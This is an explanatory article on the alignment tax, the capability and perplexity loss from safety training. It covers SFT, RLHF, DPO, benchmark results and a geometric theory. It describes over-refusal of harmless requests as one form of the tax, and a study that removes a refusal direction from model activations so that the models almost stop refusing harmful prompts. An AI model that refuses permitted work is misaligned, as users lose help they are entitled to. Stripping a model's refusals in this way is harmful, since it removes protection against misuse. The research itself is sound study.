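# The alignment tax: whether safety training degrades language models, and when calibration objectives reverse the cost

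## How language models are trained, scored and made safe

The alignment tax is the quality a language model loses when its developers train it to be helpful and safe. After such training, a model may predict ordinary text less well, do worse on reading or translation tests, refuse harmless questions, or show more confidence than its accuracy warrants. Sometimes quality rises instead, which researchers call a negative tax or an alignment bonus. Whether quality falls or rises, and by how much, depends on the training method and on how quality is measured.

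### Predicting the next token

Given the beginning of a text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained their models on 400 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages and books. Pretraining produces a base model, and all later training is called post-training.

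The usual score for prediction is the log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that occurred:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token in position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, the log loss, is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here exactly 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both scores. If the third probability drops to 0.01 and the other two stay the same, the log loss rises to 2.23 and the perplexity to 9.3. One token with a very low probability more than doubles the perplexity of the whole text,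 so perplexity reacts strongly to any training that concentrates probability on a few favoured phrasings.

A model minimizes its expected log loss by giving each continuation the probability with which it occurs. This is useful for forecasting but can be a problem in an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers about it.

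Base models also have trouble with plain instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3 for a short story in French about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced several more story prompts, which is a plausible way for a web page to continue but doesn't help the person asking. Wherever the likely continuation differs from the answer the user wants, training the model to give that answer makes it somewhat worse at predicting text.

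### Imitating example answers

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on those answers with essentially the loss it had before. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives it as a sum over the tokens of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_{<i})$$

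Supervised fine-tuning changes only the training data, from internet text to what a labeler thinks an assistant should write. It was the first of three steps that Ouyang and colleagues used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. With a team of about 40 contractors, they collected demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts and trained on them for 16 passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first pass, but human ratings of the answers kept improving, so log loss and human judgement had diverged before any reinforcement learning.

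Developers can teach refusals in the same way. A prompt might ask for help building a bomb, and the example answer politely declines. SFT then raises the probability of that refusal, token by token. The loss has no term for answers that a labeler would have rejected. The total probability of all other answers must fall because probabilities sum to one, but the loss doesn't distinguish dangerous answers from clumsy ones. A single refusal also doesn't show where harmful requests end and harmless ones begin, so the model has to learn that from the contrast with other examples.

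### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

The second step fits a reward model to these pairs. This is a language model with its last layer removed and a new one in its place, so that it reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry assumption about how rewards relate to choices. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, then

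$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is also a log loss, but on human choices. Those choices are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by labelers whose data they had not trained on.

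In the third step the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Maximising reward alone would go wrong, because the reward model is only accurate on answers like those it has seen. Rafailov and colleagues add a second danger, that the model collapses onto a few high-reward answers and loses its variety. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

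$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In this formula, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the new model generates. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The starting model is normally the SFT model, so the penalty limits the distance from a model that already differs from the base model. This matters when comparing studies, because some report losses relative to the base model and others relative to the SFT model.

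This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The new probability is proportional to the old one times $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms, solving for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

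Suppose the starting model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time and refuses 20%, and the reward model scores refusal one point higher than compliance. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of refusal by $e \approx 2.7$, which raises the refusal rate to about 40%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the model refuses 99.98% of the time.

In theory, RLHF does not change the relative odds of two answers with equal reward, whatever the value of $\beta$, so a tax should arise only where the reward is higher for worse answers. In practice, the same weights produce the answers to all prompts, so a change that the optimiser makes for one kind of prompt can also affect the answers to others.

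### Preferences without a separate reward model

A badly trained reward model can spoil everything downstream of it, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives as a motive for doing without one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does so by reading the optimum backwards. If the optimal model follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the optimal model:

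$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible answers that nobody can afford to compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the two language models, averaged over the preference pairs:

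$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w) - m(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad m(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $m(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer above its value in the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without fitting a reward model or generating answers during training. The KL constraint enters through the reference model rather than an explicit term, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it weights pairs more heavily when the model currently ranks them in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate.

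Unlike SFT, DPO therefore explicitly trains the model against particular answers. Its constraint is loose, because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. Doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected one's gives the same loss as halving the preferred answer's probability and dividing the rejected one's by eight. In the second case, both answers become less likely, and the lost probability goes to text that no labeler looked at.

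### Safety data, and why it pulls against helpfulness

Safety training uses the same methods on different examples. In SFT, each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. In preference optimisation, each example has a harmful request and two answers, with the refusal preferred to the compliant answer. Developers can also include harmless questions that sound dangerous, with a direct answer preferred to a refusal.

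Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, proposed that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They expected helpfulness and harmlessness to conflict whenever someone asks for help with a harmful activity. Such requests are hard to judge when the prompt does not reveal its purpose. For example, a question about what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous may come from a worried parent or from someone who means harm. Ouyang and colleagues mention toxic text, which is offensive in a customer chatbot but useful to an engineer who needs examples to train a toxicity filter.

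A reward model has to reduce this conflict to one number. Labelers who put helpfulness first will rank the full answer on top, and those who put harmlessness first will rank the refusal on top. A reward model trained on both groups settles somewhere between them, and the optimum above then amplifies whatever small difference in reward is left. If labelers favour refusal in only 57% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry difference in reward is about 0.3 points, and with $\beta = 0.05$ that multiplies the odds of refusing by roughly 400. A slight preference among labelers can thus make the model behave one way almost every time, and one form this takes is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

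Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, and to reverse that order in the final evaluations. InstructGPT consequently followed most instructions, including harmful ones. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

### Where the phrase comes from

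"Alignment tax" originally covered much more than model quality. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky for the idea and Paul Christiano for popularizing the term. In 2017 Yudkowsky proposed, in a piece the Alignment Forum hosts as *Aligning adds time*, that a responsible project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that cut every corner. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked that aligned agents cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned ones.

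Christiano mapped the field in a 2019 talk, which he shared as *AI alignment landscape*. Rohin Shah's summary under that post describes the alignment tax as "extra technical cost for safety". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry counts developer time, computing power and lost performance as parts of the tax. It also attributes to Christiano two ways of dealing with it: persuading companies and governments to accept it, or reducing it through algorithms that are easier to align.

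The term took on a narrower sense in experiments on language models. Askell and colleagues tested whether aligned models are weaker than raw ones by running the same benchmarks with and without their intervention. Ouyang and colleagues used "alignment tax" for the drop in scores on public language tasks that followed RLHF. By January 2023, Jan Leike, a co-author of Ouyang's OpenAI paper, had called this loss a performance tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separating it from taxes on development effort and time to deployment.

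The two experimental papers had little to do with refusals. Anthropic's intervention was a long prompt of 14 fictional conversations, and the assistant didn't refuse a harmful request in any of them. OpenAI's training data favoured helpfulness over harmlessness. Both papers measured how much performance a text predictor loses when it is turned into an assistant, but left open how much safety data adds to that loss.

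## What counts as an alignment tax

Experimenters measure the alignment tax by subtraction. They score a model on some test, align it, score it again and take the difference. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write this as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the model's weights before alignment, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ for the weights afterwards, and $\Phi$ for a score on which higher is better. A positive difference is a tax and a negative one is a bonus.

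The size of the tax depends on the test. Sun and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on 10,000 safety examples. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 67.3 to 57.1, a tax of 10.2 points. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the tax was only 1.1 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model gained 1.7 points, but the gain means little because its scores before and after training were both slightly below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

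The size of the tax also depends on how much safety the training achieved. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) therefore measures the capability lost in bringing a model from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. In Sun and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, DPO reduced capability less than SFT but also improved safety less. SFT on the safety data lowered the IFEval score by 7.0 points and raised the score on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 44.8 to 90.5. DPO lowered IFEval by only 1.1 points but raised StrongREJECT only to 63.6. On the Llama model, where both methods reached about 97 on StrongREJECT, DPO lowered IFEval by 26.1 points and SFT lowered it by 10.2.

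*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests converting lost points into the extra computation the aligned model needs to regain its old score. If the model always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The conversion only works where extra attempts help, and they don't if the model refuses every time.

### The choice of comparison model

Sun and colleagues define the tax relative to a pretrained model, but their experiments start from models that already follow instructions. The two comparisons can have opposite signs. Suppose a base model scores 60 on a test, the chat model built from it scores 70, and the same chat model scores 67 after further training on refusals. Relative to the base model, alignment raised the score by 7 points. Relative to the chat model, the safety data lowered it by 3. Both figures are correct, but the first includes everything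 the model learned about answering questions in the expected form, most of which has nothing to do with safety.

Adding safety data to a finished chat model is a better comparison, but still imperfect, because any further training on a narrow set of examples can do damage. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ordinary SFT on safety data made the reasoning model s1.1-7B safer but worse at reasoning. When the safety data was first reworked to be closer to the model's own output, the model kept more of its reasoning ability and was at least about as safe. Some of the loss therefore probably came from the unfamiliar form of the answers rather than their safety content. A direct control would be to train the same model on equally unfamiliar text that has no safety content.

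Developers can avoid much of this problem by training two models the same way, except that one gets no safety training. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes as snapshots without safeguards or other harmlessness training. The performance gap between such a version and the full model is a good estimate of how much safety training degrades the model. Anthropic mainly uses these versions, however, to find out how dangerous a model's abilities could be.

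*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) compares another matched pair of models, built with the same architecture, pretraining data and post-training apart from the safety-training method. One learned to refuse harmful requests, and the other learned from a method that focuses on the safety of the answer. This isolates the effect of the method, but it can't show how much safety training degrades a model in total, because both models had some. The paper also compares OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, products that differ in architecture, data and overall ability as well.

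Some research on the "alignment tax" studies only base models, which have had no safety training, so their scores can't show how safety training affects performance. *The Alignment Tax Is Not a Law of Nature* (Amin, 2026), for example, describes a study of 63 base models that tested whether reasoning and truthfulness scores rise together as models grow. The technical account, *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026), reports that in five model families, the relation between benchmark scores changes from negative to positive when the scores are divided by model width, the length of the model's internal activation vectors. That division can create a positive relation by itself. If one score rises from 40 to 60 and another falls from 40 to 30 while width quadruples, the divided scores fall from 40 to 15 and from 40 to 7.5 (taking the original width as 1).

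### Forgetting, suppression and refusal

A model can score lower because it has lost an ability, still has the ability but no longer uses it, or declines to answer.

Forgetting happens when new training changes weights that an old skill depended on. If an update that lowers the safety loss also raises the loss on coding problems, the model becomes safer but worse at coding. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to this kind of interference. They list the choice of data, badly specified objectives and poorly calibrated refusals among the other possible causes.

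In suppression, the relevant information survives inside the model but has less effect on its output. Researchers look for this information with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found an example in the reverse of the alignment tax, where training on harmless reasoning data made two Qwen2.5 models less safe. The share of harmful requests they fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% in the smaller model and from 13% to 25% in the larger. A probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with about 98% accuracy, but a second probe, which predicted whether the model would comply, now did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. So the models still detected harm, but this affected their answers less.

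Safety training might also hide a skill without removing it. A probe alone can't prove this, since information can be present in the activations even if the model can't use it. The idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing the underlying representations is a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, not yet a settled explanation, according to *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban's (2026) survey of 373 studies.

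Refusals are easier to identify because they are visible in the answers. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) measures them separately from ability. It tests ability with standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. To measure refusals, it uses a second language model to sort each reply to a harmless request into one of four classes: helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partial refusal or full refusal. If a model's benchmark scores hold steady while it refuses more harmless requests, its tax is over-refusal.

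A refusal can look like inability unless the two are separated. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need. The fully trained model refused, so its result did not measure its ability.

Scores can also drop without any change to the weights. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are one model in two configurations. Anthropic reports broadly comparable scores for the two, except where Fable 5's safety classifiers trigger and its scores fall to about the level of the older Claude Opus 4.8. Safeguards had a similar effect on Opus 4.8, which was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests when run without them, but about equal when run with them. This loss affects users just as forgetting would, but more careful training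 would not remove it.

### Young's geometric theory

Subtraction gives the tax only after alignment. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes to predict it beforehand from a model's representations, the vectors of activations that the model computes for a text at a given layer. The theory assumes that safety and capabilities correspond to straight directions in the space of these vectors. It uses four quantities:

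- The safety direction $v$ is a vector of length 1. The further a representation lies along it, the more safety-relevant content it has.
- The capability direction $c$, also of length 1, is the direction in which a capability score rises fastest from the model's starting point. Each capability has its own.
- The shift $\delta$ is the change that alignment makes to the representation.
- The budget $B$ is the greatest length that $\delta$ may have. It stands for the KL penalty.

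The safety gain is the component of the shift $\delta$ along the safety direction $v$, so $\Delta_S = v \cdot \delta$. The change in a capability with direction $c$ is $\Delta_C = c \cdot \delta$. Young's tax rate $\tau$ is the squared length of the projection of $v$ onto the span of the capability directions. For a single capability at an angle $\alpha$ to safety, $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$.

To find the best possible trade-off, fix the capability change at $\Delta_C$. This uses up a length of $\Delta_C$ along $c$, and by Pythagoras leaves at most $\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$ for movement at right angles to $c$. The safety direction has a component of $\cos\alpha$ along $c$ and $\sin\alpha$ at right angles to it. The greatest safety gain is therefore

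$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

Setting $\Delta_C = 0$ gives what Young calls tax-free safety, $B\sin\alpha$, which equals $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. The greatest safety gain of all is $B$. The model reaches it by moving straight along $v$, and its capability then changes by $B\cos\alpha$. For $B = 1$ the formula gives these values:

| Angle between safety and capability | Tax rate | Tax-free safety | Capability change at greatest safety |
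|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The tax rate is a squared cosine, so it does not keep the cosine's sign, which determines whether alignment brings a tax or a bonus. The rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, and every quantity that Young derives from the rate alone is also the same at both angles. But the safest model is more capable than the original at 60 degrees and less capable at 120. If a developer requires a capability gain of 0.5, the available safety gain is 1 at 60 degrees but only 0.5 at 120.

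The same problem affects Young's reading of the extreme cases. At an angle of zero, the formula reduces to $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$. Young calls this a "linear tradeoff", but it means that safety and capability rise together, one for one. The real trade-off is at 180 degrees, where $\Delta_S = -\Delta_C$. Young later describes an "entangled regime" near zero degrees, in which any safety gain reduces capability by almost as much, but this description also fits only angles near 180 degrees. The slip may come from the term "principal angle", which Young uses for $\alpha$. Principal angles are measured between lines or planes, and since a line points both ways, they never exceed 90 degrees.

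Young also derives a condition for a negative tax, which is that the capability part of the shift has a positive projection onto the safety direction. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a capability loss can meet the condition. At 120 degrees the cosine is negative, and multiplying it by a negative change gives a positive projection. The simple fix is to report the cosine instead of its square.

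The theory also predicts how the tax depends on model width $d$. Young splits the rate into two parts:

$$\tau = \tau_0 + R(d)$$

The second part comes from crowding. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features overlap a little. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a squared cosine of $1/d$ on average, so 100 unrelated capabilities add about $100/d$ to the tax rate. That is 0.024 at a width of 4,096 and 0.012 at 8,192. This part shrinks toward zero as models get wider, unless the number of capabilities grows in proportion.

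The first part, $\tau_0$, comes from overlaps that the data and tasks impose, so making the model wider doesn't remove it. Young's example is persuasive writing, which relies on modelling the reader's beliefs and anticipating objections, as manipulation does. If so, a model can't unlearn one without harming the other. But $\tau_0$ is also a sum of squares, so some of it could be a lasting benefit.

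Young proposes to test the split by plotting the tax on each task against model width within a model family. If the tax on a task keeps falling as width grows, it would belong to the crowding part. If it levels off, the task would have a lasting overlap with safety. The paper doesn't include this experiment. It does show that the theory fits earlier results, including those from weight averaging and from null-space methods, which keep safety updates out of capability directions. Young doesn't count these results as evidence, since any model that ranges from full conflict to independence would also fit them.

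Nobody appears to have measured the angles before safety training and then checked whether the predicted losses occurred. The closest measurement is by Zhu and colleagues, who were not testing Young's theory. They took a safety direction from the difference between refusals and compliant answers to 520 harmful prompts, and a reasoning direction from the difference between correct and incorrect solutions. In the middle and deep layers of both Qwen models, the cosine between the two directions was negative, averaging about -0.13. Under Young's formula, that gives an angle of about 97 degrees and a tax rate of 0.017. A developer could then get 99% of the maximum safety gain without losing any reasoning ability, and getting the last 1% would reduce capability by 0.13.

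This is weak evidence for a small tax of the kind Young describes. The correct solutions were reference answers and the incorrect ones were the model's own, so the reasoning direction may partly reflect who wrote the text. The smaller model became less safe after reasoning training, but on average it barely moved along the safety direction in the layers that Zhu and colleagues singled out. Two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did not reproduce the effect.

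Another experiment bears on Young's simplest assumption, that safety is a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed one refusal direction from the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The models almost stopped refusing harmful prompts on two kinds of safety test, but they still refused about 30–50% of prompts in categories unrelated to safety. A single direction may therefore be adequate for refusing harmful requests, but not for refusal in general.

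Young also acknowledges that the formulas hold only for small shifts, since larger ones may rotate the directions themselves, and that they describe average behaviour rather than the worst cases an attacker would look for.

### The argument for a negative tax

LessWrong's entry on the alignment tax treats "No Tax" as the best case. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from September 2024, proposes a better one, in which alignment itself makes a system more capable. Its argument has five steps:

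1. Companies will keep building more capable AI, because the economic incentives are too strong to resist.
2. They will adopt any technique that greatly improves their models, whether or not they care about safety.
3. Some techniques make models both safer and more capable. RLHF makes outputs less toxic and improves performance, and GPT-4 is both more aligned and far more useful than its base model.
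4. Researchers can find more techniques of this kind, perhaps by building concern for other agents into a system's goals.
5. Alignment researchers should therefore look for them, and should not avoid all work that might advance capabilities.

The essay calls the idea speculative and predicts that RLHF will not scale. Its first step is a forecast about politics and markets, and its fourth is an assumption about future research. Researchers can test only the third on existing models, and the evidence for it is weaker than it appears.

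GPT-4 differs from its base model in all of its post-training, of which safety training is only a part. Much of its added usefulness comes from learning to answer requests, which it could have done without learning to refuse any. The same is true of InstructGPT. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but adds that this result leaves out content restrictions, which might carry their own tax. Isolating the effect of safety data would require comparing the chat model with a helpful-only version of it. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point, predicting that RLHF with raters who reward only helpfulness would preserve or improve capabilities.

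The essay's reply is that RLHF accounts for differences between GPT-4 and its base model that go far beyond whether the model uses rude words. That is true, but it supports the objection, because the broader those differences are, the smaller the share of them that safety data is likely to explain.

Much of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. If it includes doing what the user asks, then alignment makes a model more useful almost by definition. If it means avoiding harm, that claim needs evidence that harmlessness training improves performance on other tasks. A follow-up essay, *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, offers more examples of alignment improving performance, but one of them is a paper on using weight averaging to reduce the tax of RLHF, which doesn't show that alignment improves performance.

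According to another comment, a negative tax is impossible in the limit, because an agent that pursues one goal will do worse at it if it also has to serve a second. This is true of an agent that already performs as well as possible, since adding a constraint can't improve on the best option. Actual models are far from that point, and safety training could happen to correct one of their weaknesses. Young's theory also depends on models having room to improve, because there is a direction in which capability rises fastest only if capability can still rise.

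One commenter says that even if alignment work produces a bonus by this measure, spending money on it is a cost when the company knows a cheaper way to get the same improvement. The authors reply that some alignment techniques may turn out to be the cheapest way.

A further comment is that alignment work can make a model more useful even if a safe transformative AI is harder to build than a dangerous one. The authors agree, but think that techniques which improve both safety and capability would still draw companies away from more dangerous designs. That depends on whether the safe design stays competitive after rivals copy its useful parts and drop the rest.

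## What aligned models lose in predicting text

Training a model to give the answers people want should make it worse at predicting ordinary text, and a short calculation shows why.

### Why perplexity should rise

Suppose a text continues with option $i$ with probability $p_i$, and a model gives that option the probability $q_i$. The model's expected log loss has two parts:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}_{\text{entropy of the text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

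A model's expected log loss is the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the text's true distribution. The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so if a base model matched the true distribution of some kind of text exactly, any training that changed those probabilities would raise its log loss.

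If a text has two possible continuations, which occur 60% and 40% of the time, a base model that matches this split has a log loss of 0.67 and a perplexity of 1.96. If the reward for the first continuation is one point higher and $\beta = 1$, RLHF multiplies that continuation's odds of 1.5 by $e$, which raises its probability under the model to about 80%. The true split is still 60/40, so the log loss rises to 0.78 and the perplexity to 2.18. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives the second continuation almost no probability, and its perplexity rises to 64, compared with 2 for random guessing.

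The KL penalty in RLHF offers little protection, because it measures divergence in the opposite direction from the one that adds to log loss. It averages over answers the new model generates, so an answer the model has stopped giving hardly counts. In the example, the penalised divergence can't exceed 0.51 however far the model moves towards the first continuation, while the other divergence has no upper limit. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, saw this kind of loss in reinforcement learning on maths problems. The base model's own solutions, including correct ones, became steadily less likely during training, as the model moved towards solutions that were already likely under the base model.

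Real base models don't match text perfectly, so a shift can also help. Taking the optimal RLHF policy and averaging over a given kind of text, the change in log loss is

$$\Delta = \log Z - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[r]}{\beta}$$

In the two-way example this is 0.71 − 0.60 = 0.11, as before. The formula also implies that perplexity should fall on text with a high enough reward, so an aligned model should be worse at predicting news reports but better at predicting good chat answers.

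### The experiment on acting and predicting

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the Llama 2 and OLMo base models with chat models built from them, measuring perplexity on nine collections of text. Three were typical pretraining sources (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers), two were news and papers published after the models' release, one was instruction data, and three were conversations with assistants.

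The chat models all had higher perplexity than their base models, on both web pages and conversations. The calculation predicts this for web pages, but the result for conversations is surprising because they resemble the text that chat models learn to write.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of model on training text from each collection, and the chat models still predicted the text less well. They also tested how well the models ranked possible next words, using passages with the last word missing. The 7-billion-parameter base model ranked an average of 7.6 wrong words above the right one, and its chat version ranked 10.0. At 70 billion parameters, the averages were 6.2 and 8.6. Overconfidence alone would not have changed the ranking, so alignment had changed more than the sharpness of the probabilities.

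The chat models predicted their own output very well. They assigned their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while base models averaged less than 0.7 on both human text and their own output.

To explain this, Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted the sampling so that chat and base models used a similar variety of short phrases. Even so, the chat models repeated the same long phrases across answers. For a typical prompt, the most common ten-token string appeared in 60% of the answers. A hundred answers about the differences between Python and JavaScript shared several identical phrases in the same order. The researchers call these phrases anchor spans and suggest that they serve as a blueprint that keeps a long answer on course but leaves little probability for documents without them.

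Repetition in aligned models is well documented, but planning is less certain. A linear probe could read upcoming tokens from a chat model's activations more accurately than from a base model's. But repetitive text is easier to predict, so the probe would probably do better on the chat model even if that model did not plan ahead.

### Which part of the training is responsible

Li and colleagues describe their chat models as RLHF models, but the models also went through supervised fine-tuning. Like other comparisons with a base model, the experiment can't show how much of the decline in text prediction comes from any one training stage or from safety data.

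Formatting might also matter, since chat models are trained with markers around each turn of a conversation. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) accounted for this by testing each instruction-tuned model with one plain prompt format and two chat formats, then keeping its best result. It used newer models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. The instruction-tuned models still had a higher loss than their base models in 117 of 144 comparisons on free text, and a lower loss in only two. Gemma's total loss on a typical chatbot answer was 125 before instruction tuning and 259 after, so the surprising result on conversations still holds.

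Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, measured perplexity per word on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and papers. Llama 2 7B scored 9.9 and its chat version scored 13.9. The 13-billion-parameter base model scored 8.8, so post-training raised the 7B model's perplexity far more than its smaller size did. The researchers also searched for kinds of text on which the models differed, and found some features of dialogue that the post-trained models predicted better. The formula's prediction about chat-like text therefore sometimes holds, though not on average.

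Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, measured perplexity before and after PPO, the reinforcement-learning stage, in models that had already been through SFT. Perplexity rose in ten of 15 runs, stayed the same in three and fell in two, and the largest rise was 12%. This was a mild test, because the models had at most 410 million parameters and trained for only 250 steps. The reward also favoured the kind of text the models had to predict, since the preferred examples were real passages from the same sources as the test text and the rejected ones were damaged copies. The paper is inconsistent about whether it scored reference text or the models' own output.

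In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence for safety data. They applied DPO to four base models, using 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text and no chat training. The table converts their log losses to perplexities and lists them with the other results.

| Starting model | Training added | Test text | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
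| Llama 2 7B | Full chat post-training | Mixed sources | 9.9 | 13.9 | 41% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Post-training up to DPO | Mixed sources | 9.8 | 12.8 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO against toxicity | Wikipedia | 7.0 | 14.7 | 112% |
| Gemma 2 2B | DPO against toxicity | Wikipedia | 100 | 172 | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO against toxicity | Wikipedia | 5.8 | 7.5 | 28% |
| GPT-2 Medium | DPO against toxicity | Wikipedia | 21.8 | 23.3 | 7% |
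| Pythia 410M, after SFT | PPO | Children's stories | 6.5 | 7.3 | 12% |
| SmolLM2 360M, after SFT | PPO | Children's stories | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0% |

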